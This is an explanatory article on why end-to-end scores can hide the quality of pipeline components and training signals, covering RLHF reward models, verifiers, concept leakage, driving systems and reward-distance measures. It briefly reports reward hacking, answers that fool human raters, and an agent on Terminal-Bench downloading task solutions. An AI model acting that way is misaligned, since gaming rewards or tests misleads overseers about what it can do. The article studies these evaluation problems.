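# Evaluating the parts of an AI pipeline as well as its final output: how end-to-end scores can hide the quality of training signals

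## Pipelines, training signals and end-to-end scores

Developers build most AI systems in stages. A question-answering service may first search a collection of documents and then write an answer from the passages it found. A chatbot goes through several rounds of training, and later rounds use data or models that earlier ones produced. People mostly compare such systems by one overall score, such as the share of test questions a system answers correctly. Some researchers argue that this score can leave the quality of the individual stages unmeasured, and that this matters most for the stages that supply the feedback a model learns from.

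A *component* is a part of a system, or of its training process, whose output an evaluator can name and inspect separately. A *pipeline* is a chain of components in which each uses what earlier ones produced. An *end-to-end score* measures only the pipeline's final output, while a *component score* measures one component's output against a standard for that output. For the question-answering service, the share of right answers is an end-to-end score, and the share of searches that return the relevant passage is a component score. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) compares the two for this kind of service. The end-to-end score is simpler to set up and reflects what users experience, but it gives little help in diagnosing a failure. Component scores show where a fault is, though they may miss bugs in how the components fit together.

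"End-to-end" also describes a way of training, in which engineers fit all parts of a system together to one final objective instead of fitting each part to its own. End-to-end scoring means evaluating only the final output, however the system was trained. Chatbots commonly go through separate training stages but receive end-to-end scores. An evaluator can also score the parts of a jointly trained system if a person can read their outputs.

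A *training signal* is information that a learning system uses to determine which outputs to favour, such as labels, preferences between two answers, numerical rewards or software test results. Many of these signals are used in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing outputs.

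### From human preferences to a benchmark score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of answers into rewards. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy.

The process starts from a model that already answers questions instead of just continuing text. People see two of its answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs for use in training or selection. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as proxies for an objective that the designer can often describe only in loose guidelines.

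The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores one point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Only the gap between scores affects these probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

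The policy then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an RL algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, measured as KL divergence, a kind of distance between the two models' output probabilities. They then test the finished policy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the initial instruction training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage.

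Collecting human preferences is expensive, and many teams use an existing reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its RLHF prompts from a public preference dataset and all its rewards from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. During the run, the developers also tracked the reward on prompts from a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard v2. These prompts were new, but the scores still came from a reward model.

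### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Where a program can check an answer, developers can do without a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a *verifier*, a program or model that checks an output and returns a pass or fail as the reward. In one of Lambert's examples, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and earns a reward of 1 if a program finds 77 as its final answer. In another, a model must write a Fibonacci function and earns the reward if its code returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. The check takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and has fewer flaws that a policy can exploit than a learned reward model does.

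Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual loop, which uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers, and the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares every answer with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

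A verifier can err in two directions. A *false positive* is its acceptance of a wrong output, and a *false negative* is its rejection of a right one. A function that merely looks up the three tested Fibonacci values would pass the test above. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The algorithm sees only the rewards and cannot tell these cases from sound ones. Suppose that a group has eight answers, two of them right:

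| What the verifier does | Passes | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects one right answer | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Training reinforces the false positive, a wrong answer, as strongly as the two right ones. It also makes the false negative, a right answer, less likely by the same amount as the six wrong ones.

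What counts as an error depends on what the designer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. A *process reward model* addresses this by scoring each reasoning step, not only the final answer.

Developers often use several of these signals to train one model. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through RL on checkable problems and later through RL that combined verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. In some newer recipes, developers first train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then transfer their skills into a single final model. A benchmark score for that final model reflects the combined effect of all these stages.

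### Components that work only in training

A retriever, the search component of a question-answering system, runs every time someone asks a question, and an evaluator can read what it returned. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a user asks whether a company's Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved text lists only shared workspaces and priority support, but the model answers yes. If the plan does include single sign-on, a score for the final answer would count this as a success, but an evaluator who reads the retrieved text can see that it doesn't support the answer.

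A reward model in RLHF runs during training and has stopped by the time a user asks a question. It affects the answer only through the policy's parameters, which also reflect pretraining, instruction data and any other rewards. No part of the answer is the reward model's own output, so an evaluator who wants to know how good the reward model was has to examine the model itself and the answers it scored. The same is true of step labels, test suites and automated judges when developers use them only for training.

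*Best-of-N* sampling applies the reward model at the time of use. The policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. An evaluator can check the N candidates to see whether the reward model picked well. In RL, by contrast, the same reward model's errors affect successive updates to the policy, and each update changes the answers the reward model scores next.

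### The argument for measuring training signals directly

The argument has four premises.

1. Training signals shape the system, because they determine which outputs the policy learns to favour.
2. The end-to-end score also depends on other things, such as the starting model and the training algorithm.
3. Signals of different quality can therefore yield the same score on a given test.
4. The difference between them can matter later, with a new model, longer training or changed conditions.

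The conclusion is that developers should measure the signals themselves as well as the final output.

In RL, training signals shape the system almost by definition. These signals include more than the reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining scores as parts of the reward function, and recommends that developers document them together with the reward model.

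Casper and colleagues give the fullest account of how end-to-end scores depend on things other than the reward model. Developers mostly use reward models when nobody can write down the true reward, so they can't check the reward model against it. Instead, they train a policy on the reward model and evaluate the policy. The result also depends on the RL algorithm, the network architecture, the amount of compute and other settings. Lambert attributes the vast majority of a finished model's potential to the base model, before any of this training. Casper and colleagues also describe a subtler problem. Developers use human approval both to train the reward model and to evaluate the policy, so errors in training and evaluation are correlated. For example, an answer that fools people gets a high reward in training and a high score in evaluation.

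Pipelines with unequal parts can get equal scores. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) gives an example with two modules that write literature reviews. Module A's reports score 0.8 times the fraction of the required papers that it receives, and module B's score 0.5 times that fraction, so A is the better writer whenever the two receive the same papers. But A's search stage finds 20% of the papers and B's finds 40%, so A's pipeline scores 0.16 and B's scores 0.20, which ranks the worse writer first. If A's search had found 25%, the pipelines would have tied. A longer test would not help, because the mismatch is systematic. A strong base model can have the same effect as the better search stage, raising the score of a policy that learned from a poor reward. Even a complete record of the policy's behaviour may not show how good the reward was, because, as Yu and colleagues note, several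 distinct rewards can explain the same behaviour.

Real pipelines can also tie on end-to-end scores for other reasons. *RaV-IDP* (2026) notes that a document-processing system that extracts a table wrongly may still answer questions about it correctly, through luck or a fallback. Chance variation also hides differences. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) presents a system that searches for training datasets. Its developers removed components one at a time and trained models on the data that the reduced system found. Across nine combinations of subject area and base model, the average change in accuracy had a standard error of 0.6 to 1.4 points, so only a change of roughly two points would have been distinguishable from chance. The largest average change was a loss of 1.85 points, slightly below that threshold.

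The argument for evaluating training signals separately depends heavily on the claim that a difference between two signals can matter later, even if the systems they produce are equally good at first. The best-known case is longer training. A policy under strong optimisation may gain reward in ways the designer did not intend, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Lambert describes how quality typically rises with the reward for a while, then falls while the reward keeps rising. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the two curves that engineers normally watch, reward and KL divergence, do not show when quality starts to fall. A benchmark score from before the fall does not show it either. The difference can also matter when a reward model is reused, as in *Rufus-Air*, which took its reward model from an earlier project. A new policy may make mistakes that a reused reward model has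 never scored.

One way to measure a training signal directly is a *static audit*, which tests the signal on a fixed set of outputs, before or apart from training. "Audit" here means a computed check. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of check from an institutional audit, which involves documentation and accountability. An *on-policy* measurement instead uses outputs from the current policy during training. Gupta and Joshi argue for measuring verifiers on-policy because a verifier's errors shift as the policy improves.

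### The case for relying on the final score

Users see a model's answers, not its reward model, so if the answers are good, a flaw in a training signal has done them no harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that the actual goal of RLHF is a good policy, which often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model, but it still recommends evaluating both. Textbook advice in language processing also favours final results. Alex's Notes' *Language Model Evaluation (Jurafsky Martin)*, a page of study notes on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, says the best way to evaluate a language model is to embed it in an application and see whether it helps. Measures that ignore the application are used because the full test is often expensive. Lambert similarly argues that later stages of training can make up for some noise in instruction data, so the overall optimisation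 matters more than any individual stage.

Component scores can also mislead, because they are proxies too. A reward model might match human judgments on nearly every answer in a test set and fail on the very answers a policy will learn to write. It might also have glaring faults that no policy ever exploits. In *From Intent to Improvement*, removing the component that supplies sample text from each dataset lowered the search score by only 0.017, the smallest effect of any component. After training, the same removal lowered accuracy by 1.43 points, the second-largest loss. An engineer who saw only the search score might therefore have removed a useful component, though the experiment is too noisy to be sure. The developers plausibly suggest that samples may matter for whether a dataset trains a model well and hardly at all for whether it ranks well in a search.

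The strength of this objection depends on what the developer plans to do next. If the product is finished, conditions are stable, and the final test captures what users want, the developer can judge from the end-to-end score whether the product is good enough, and component scores mainly help with repairs. A developer who plans to train the next model on the same signal needs information about the signal that the last model's score may not provide. Even then, measuring the signal directly is useful only if some test of a training signal predicts how well a policy will turn out after training on it. The four premises don't include this assumption, but benchmarks for reward models depend on it.

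## What modular and end-to-end systems let an evaluator measure

How much of a system an evaluator can measure depends on how engineers built it. Self-driving systems, for example, vary widely in design. In the traditional design, *perception* finds the cars, pedestrians and lanes around the vehicle, *prediction* forecasts how other road users will move, and *planning* chooses the vehicle's path. Some newer systems train these parts together, and others go straight from camera images to steering.

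### Three ways to build a driving system

| Arrangement | What an evaluator can observe | Is there a correct value to compare it with? | Can engineers repair a fault locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained modules | The output of every stage | Yes for perception, less clearly for prediction and planning | Yes, though the driving may not improve |
| Joint training with intermediate outputs | Readable outputs, plus learned vectors that link the parts | For the readable outputs only | Sometimes, but other parts may need retraining |
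| One network with no intermediate outputs | Camera images and steering | For the steering only | Rarely |

In a modular system, perception has the clearest standard. People can mark every pedestrian in a recorded scene, and an evaluator can count how many the module found. For prediction, the recording shows where each road user went, although they could easily have done something else. Planning has no single right answer, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a recorded path is only what one driver did on one occasion.

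If perception misses cyclists at night, engineers can retrain it on night scenes and leave the planner alone, but it is harder to know whether the car will then drive better. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts learned modules with a program that computes taxes. Each part of the tax program has a specification, so its output is either right or wrong for the input it received, and fixing one part should never make the program less correct. A learned detector has no such specification, and engineers can only measure its accuracy on examples. Later modules may also have adapted to its usual mistakes, so a better detector can make the whole system worse. Baidu's Apollo driving system combined 18 learned models, so engineers have many places to look for the cause of a bad turn.

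UniAD, a 2023 system described in *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), puts perception, prediction and planning in one network. The parts pass learned vectors to one another and are trained together to improve the final plan. An evaluator can still compare the detected objects with human labels, but the vectors may contain information that those readable outputs don't show. According to Guan and colleagues, it may be unclear which part of such a system is responsible for good driving, and failures can be harder to debug than in separate modules. They also ask developers to report which intermediate outputs remain when the car drives. Some networks detect objects only to aid training, and engineers remove that output afterwards.

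PilotNet, which Nvidia presented in 2016, turned front-camera images into steering commands. An evaluator can compare its steering with a human driver's, but no output shows whether the network detected a cyclist. Singh (2023) writes in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning* that when such a system misbehaves, it is extremely hard to find a targeted improvement, so engineers can do little but train on more data.

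### Concept leakage

Joint training can change what an intermediate output means, even if its label and accuracy stay the same. The best evidence comes from *concept bottleneck models*, which predict a list of human-named concepts and then use those predictions to produce an answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The concept stage corresponds to perception in a self-driving car, and the grading stage to planning.

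They trained the model in three ways. Independent training fits the two stages separately and gives the grading stage the true concept values. Sequential training fits the concept stage first and then trains the grading stage on its predictions. Joint training fits both at once, to minimise

error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. The three versions had nearly equal component scores: the average concept error was 0.53 for independent and sequential training and 0.54 for joint training. Koh and colleagues also tried to read the concepts out of an ordinary network that had never seen concept labels, using a simple model fitted to its internal activity. The error was 0.68, so this method recovered less than a built-in concept stage did.

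Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether the concept outputs carried only the concepts. They used the same x-ray data but allowed the model one concept at a time, so everything the grading stage knew about the x-ray had to pass through a single number. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the true value of that concept:

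| What the grading stage received | Error in the grade, across the ten concepts |
|---|---|
| The concept's true value | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Output of an independently trained model | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Output of a jointly trained model | 0.44 to 0.50 |

With all ten concepts, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.42, so it predicted almost as well from one number as from ten. It could not have done this if the one number represented only bone spurs, so the number must also have carried other information. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

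Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) made the effect easy to calculate in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They generated data from three independent quantities, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The task was to predict whether at least two were positive, but only two of the quantities had concept labels. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. In the other half of cases, the answer depends on the third quantity, so a prediction from the two signs alone can't do better than chance. The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. In a quarter of such pairs, the two signs don't determine the answer for either case, so the best possible score from the signs alone is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. A network that received the true signs scored exactly that,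 while the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of the jointly trained model's two concept outputs also predicted the third quantity with an AUC of about 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

Separate training reduces leakage but does not rule it out. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a concept stage to judge whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using only images of other digits. A second model then had to tell odd digits from even ones using those two outputs. Since no image showed a four or a five, the true labels were always "no" and would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%. It could do this because the outputs were degrees of confidence, and how closely an image resembles a four gives some information about which other digit it is.

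If a self-driving car's perception and planning modules are trained together, the confidence score for a detected pedestrian might come to encode whether the human driver in the training data braked. The perception module could still score well against human labels, but an engineer who corrected the confidence score by hand would also erase information that the planner had learned to use.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a direct test for leakage. The experimenters shuffle the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about them, and retrain the model. If the model uses only the concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten categories. One established design leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage. Because the test requires retraining, it evaluates a design rather than a particular finished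 model.

Concept accuracy is a weaker guide to leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that, in jointly trained models, poorly detected concepts leaked more information about the task than well-detected ones. But a model with high concept accuracy can still leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares two bird classifiers with 22 labelled concepts each, one of which also has 500 unlabelled outputs that can carry other information. Their concept scores were almost equal, at 93.65% and 93.90%, but the model with the extra outputs named the species correctly 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for the other.

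Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a reason to allow some leakage. The 22 concepts do not contain enough information to identify the species, so a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. Leakage also does not have to prevent local repair. The leaky model was penalized during training for wrong answers it gave after all its concepts had been set to their true values, and its accuracy rose when someone corrected its concepts.

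### The case for training the parts together

The same limit applies to the interfaces in a car. A planner that receives only a list of objects and positions cannot use anything the list omits, such as which way a pedestrian is looking. Guan and colleagues add that detection metrics may be only weakly related to good planning, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. A detector could improve its score by finding more parked cars in the distance without changing how the car drives.

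*UniTeD* (2026) compares separate and joint training of perception and planning, using the same type of planner. Joint training raised PDMS, a composite driving score, by 2.8 points. The developers attribute the gain to less information lost between stages and fewer accumulated errors. This is plausible, but the comparison does not measure the two effects individually.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, which is trained without human labels for perception or prediction. UniAD uses such labels for five tasks. UAD's planned paths were on average 0.13 metres closer to the recorded ones than UniAD's, and it used 44.3% of UniAD's training resources. Comparing paths with a recording can't show whether a car recovers from its own mistakes. In a simulator, where the car's earlier decisions affect what happens next, UAD's driving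 score was 41 points higher than that of VAD, another system with labelled stages.

These results support training the parts together, but engineers can still keep some interfaces between them. Guan and colleagues observe that many recent systems are trained as a whole towards the final plan but still output information that safety checks need, such as free space, lane layout and candidate paths.

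### Training reward models on the pipeline's result

*PARM* (Fan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models. Its pipeline solves optimisation problems stated in words, such as how to schedule a factory. One language model turns the problem into a mathematical formulation, and another turns the formulation into code. Each stage produces 32 candidates, and a reward model picks the one to pass on.

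An ordinary reward model judges a formulation by itself. It may prefer one that is correct but so complicated that the next model cannot write working code for it. Fan and colleagues therefore ran the whole pipeline on a separate set of problems and labelled the candidates by the outcome. A formulation counted as good if at least one program written from it passed the final check, and a program counted as good if it passed. They retrained both reward models on these labels and left the two language models unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved with one family of language models (Qwen) and one type of reward model (Skywork):

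| Test set | Problems | No reward model | Off-the-shelf reward models | Retrained on final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 100 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| NLP4LP | 65 | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| ComplexOR | 19 | 11% | 16% | 11% |

Retraining the reward models helped on three problem sets and hurt on the smallest, by one problem. Most of the gains also amounted to only a few problems. When the pipeline had one round to debug its own code, the advantage of retraining on NL4Opt almost disappeared. The retrained reward models reached 52%, the off-the-shelf ones 51%, and the pipeline without a reward model 53%. A larger test used 1,319 school mathematics problems, with a plan in place of the formulation. Accuracy rose from 92.7% without reward models to 96.3% with retrained ones, but this test did not include off-the-shelf reward models.

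The off-the-shelf models were not trained on these pipelines, so part of the gain may come from training on similar problems rather than from using final results. A fairer comparison would include a second set of reward models retrained on the same problems, using experts' judgments of each formulation on its merits.

The new labels also change the formulation score, which now measures how useful a formulation is to one particular code model. A correct formulation gets a bad label if the code model cannot implement it, and a flawed one gets a good label if a program happens to reach the right answer. The score is the right measure for running this pipeline, but it could mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the mathematics is correct or who plans to replace the code model.

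### Auditing how a single network was trained

A network without readable stages usually still comes from a modular training process. People or programs collected its data, labelled it and defined its rewards, and an evaluator can examine each of these without understanding the network. UAD, for example, uses the output of GroundingDINO, an existing image detector, to learn where objects are. An evaluator could check those detections against human labels before anyone trains the driving network. An evaluator could also check a chatbot's preference data, reward models and verifiers, if the developer has kept them and grants access.

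An evaluator can sometimes find a gap in the training signal just by reading the reward formula. Singh describes experiments in CARLA, a driving simulator, in which the reward increased with speed and progress towards the destination and decreased with collision damage and with driving on the sidewalk or in the opposite lane. The reward had no term for red lights, and the experiments let the car ignore them. A test route without traffic lights would not reveal this gap.

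An audit of this kind must consider what the network can learn from the signal. In a method called Learning by Cheating, engineers first train a teacher that knows the exact position of everything in the simulator, then train a camera-based student to copy it. A teacher that brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a truck is driving well, but the student cannot see the pedestrian, so it cannot learn when to brake. Guan and colleagues therefore distinguish how well a teacher drives from how well a student can learn from it. Even when the training signal is sound, only tests of the network can show whether it learned what the designer intended.

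### The software around a single model

Even a single model often runs inside a larger system. A coding agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs its commands and decides when to retry. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks credit the model with results produced by the whole system. All of them work at Tessl, which builds tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the surrounding software matters.

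Their main evidence is a set of leaderboard entries from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a computer terminal. Nine harnesses ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and their scores ranged from 58.0% with Claude Code to 79.8% with ForgeCode. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that ForgeCode's agent downloaded the solution from the internet in several cases, and that the organisers rescored those trials. Without ForgeCode, the range is still about 17 points, from 58.0% to 75.3%.

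More recent entries show smaller gaps. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with one harness and 78.2% with another, and Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% and 80.4%. Each comparison covers only two harnesses, so the full range may be wider. The gap for Claude 5 Fable is small enough to be chance. Overall, the leaderboard entries are good evidence that the harness can affect scores a great deal, but they cannot show which part of a harness is responsible, because the harnesses differ in many ways at once.

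Gorinova and colleagues want component scores alongside end-to-end ones, much as programmers test both individual functions and the whole program. Their system, NS2, checks its tests with mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. If the tests miss most of them, a high pass rate may reflect weak tests more than good code.

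## What theory says a final score can reveal

Mutation testing measures a test suite directly, but researchers have usually judged learned rewards indirectly, by training a policy on them and observing its behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) named this the *rollout method* because the evaluator inspects rollouts, or recorded runs, of the policy.

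### The rollout method

The rollout method can give a wrong verdict in either direction. It produces a false negative when the reward matches what users want but the RL algorithm fails to find a policy that earns much of it. The evaluator sees bad behaviour and blames the reward. It produces a false positive when the reward is faulty but the policy behaves well in the test environment. (Here the terms describe a verdict on a reward, not a verifier's verdict on an answer.)

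Gleave and colleagues illustrate the false positive with an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there under either ranking, so its behaviour does not reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. More tests with A available would not help, because the agent never has to choose between B and C in them.

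The method also takes a lot of computation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects it because training any policy in the paper's environments is computationally demanding and finding the best one is intractable. The paper instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a varied set of recorded runs.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that can be computed without training a policy. It applies to reward functions of the form R(s, a, s′), which give the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1.

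Two rewards can look very different and still favour the same policies, so a useful distance must ignore some differences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, and neither does *potential shaping*, which engineers use to give an agent hints on the way to a distant goal. Shaping assigns each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state), which the agent's actions cannot affect. Any other addition to the reward will change the best policy in some environments.

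EPIC first removes the shaping. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If m is the average of Φ over the random states, the effect of shaping on each term is:

| Term | Amount that shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
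| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

The right-hand column sums to zero, so a reward and its shaped version end up identical.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. Correlation ignores scale, which takes care of multiplication by a positive number. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

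and runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones.

In the three-state example, suppose the true reward for entering A, B or C is 2, 1 or 0, and the learned reward is 2, 0 or 1. Because these rewards depend only on the state entered, the conversion just subtracts the average, leaving (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). With equal coverage of the three states, their correlation is 0.5 and the EPIC distance is also 0.5. The rollout method would show no difference while A is reachable. The EPIC distance would also fail to show the fault if the coverage left out B or C, because it would be zero when both rewards rank A above the other remaining state.

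For a chatbot that writes one answer to each prompt, the counterpart of shaping is to add the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt. The constant can differ between prompts. Adding it doesn't change which answer is best, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean.

### What a small distance guarantees

*Regret* is the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues proved that

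regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward and D is the EPIC distance. K expresses the coverage condition. At every time step, K times the coverage probability of a transition must be at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition. If a best policy makes some transition half the time and the coverage distribution includes it once in a thousand draws, K is at least 500. If the coverage never includes it, no K is large enough and the theorem guarantees nothing.

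If a learned reward is close to the true one on all the relevant transitions, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward will score close to the best possible under the true one. This holds even in environments where nobody has tested a policy, as long as the coverage condition holds there too, whereas the rollout method gives no such guarantee.

The bound is too loose to serve as an estimate of regret. In a grid of nine cells with five possible moves, K can be as large as 405 under uniform coverage. With K = 405 and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ‖R‖ × D by 648,000. The theorem also concerns the best possible policies, which real training may not find.

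Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how well trained policies do. In a simulated maze, an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies on the true reward, on four learned rewards and on one they had designed to defeat the measure. They then repeated the training with the wall in another place. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Reward | Distance, coverage from random actions | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
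|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to deceive | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two adversarial methods show how a final score can hide a bad reward. Both train a policy alongside the reward, and in the first maze these original policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. An evaluator who looked only at these returns would have approved both rewards. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did about as badly as those trained on Mirage. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the routes the original policies took but wrong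 elsewhere.

The Mirage reward shows why coverage matters. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An agent acting at random rarely gets there, so Mirage's measured distance from the true reward was smaller than that of any learned reward. Mixing in an expert's actions produced enough visits to reveal the fault. With only six rewards, the experiment can't establish how well the distance predicts performance in general.

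Measuring a learned reward's distance from the true reward requires the true reward or a trusted stand-in, and evaluators rarely have either outside benchmarks. If a stand-in is within distance ε of the true reward, the learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in, but someone still has to establish ε. Calculating the distance exactly also requires the reward for every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. In larger ones, evaluators work from samples.

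EPIC also does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from. It assigns zero distance between a reward given only at the goal and a shaped version that adds intermediate rewards, though an RL algorithm may succeed only with the shaped version. The rollout method's "false negative" may be exactly what a developer needs to know when training a policy with a particular algorithm.

### Why a bad reward may do no harm

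A small EPIC distance limits regret, but a large one doesn't mean there will be regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance computed from the rewards alone can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. They give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies then have the same expected return, so even optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward causes no regret.

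Less extreme cases are common. In one of the EPIC paper's grid examples, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same best route as long as the agent's moves always succeed. When the agent sometimes slips, the best route under Cliff takes a detour that incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions. So the distance alone can't show whether the difference between the rewards will change the best route.

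A distance designed for one known environment can avoid the counterexample by treating rewards as equivalent when they rank that environment's policies the same way. *STARC* (2023) develops a family of such distances, which, according to Yu and colleagues, bound the difference in performance from both above and below. *STARC* also shows that EPIC gives neither bound under *STARC*'s definition of worst-case regret. This does not refute the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, which defines regret differently, but it means their guarantee is weaker than it may first appear.

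### Transitions that cannot happen

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object to how EPIC removes shaping in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). EPIC's formula averages over random pairs of states, whether or not an agent could get from one to the other. For a home robot, some of these pairs would mean teleporting across a room. A learned reward isn't trained on such transitions, so the values it gives them are arbitrary, and they affect the distance EPIC computes.

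The *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) instead draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves, so most of the transitions it averages are ones the robot could make. One term still pairs states imperfectly, taking the start from one sampled step and the end from another, but the two states are close together. Reward shaping still cancels out. In simulations of several agents navigating and of a robot arm moving objects, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

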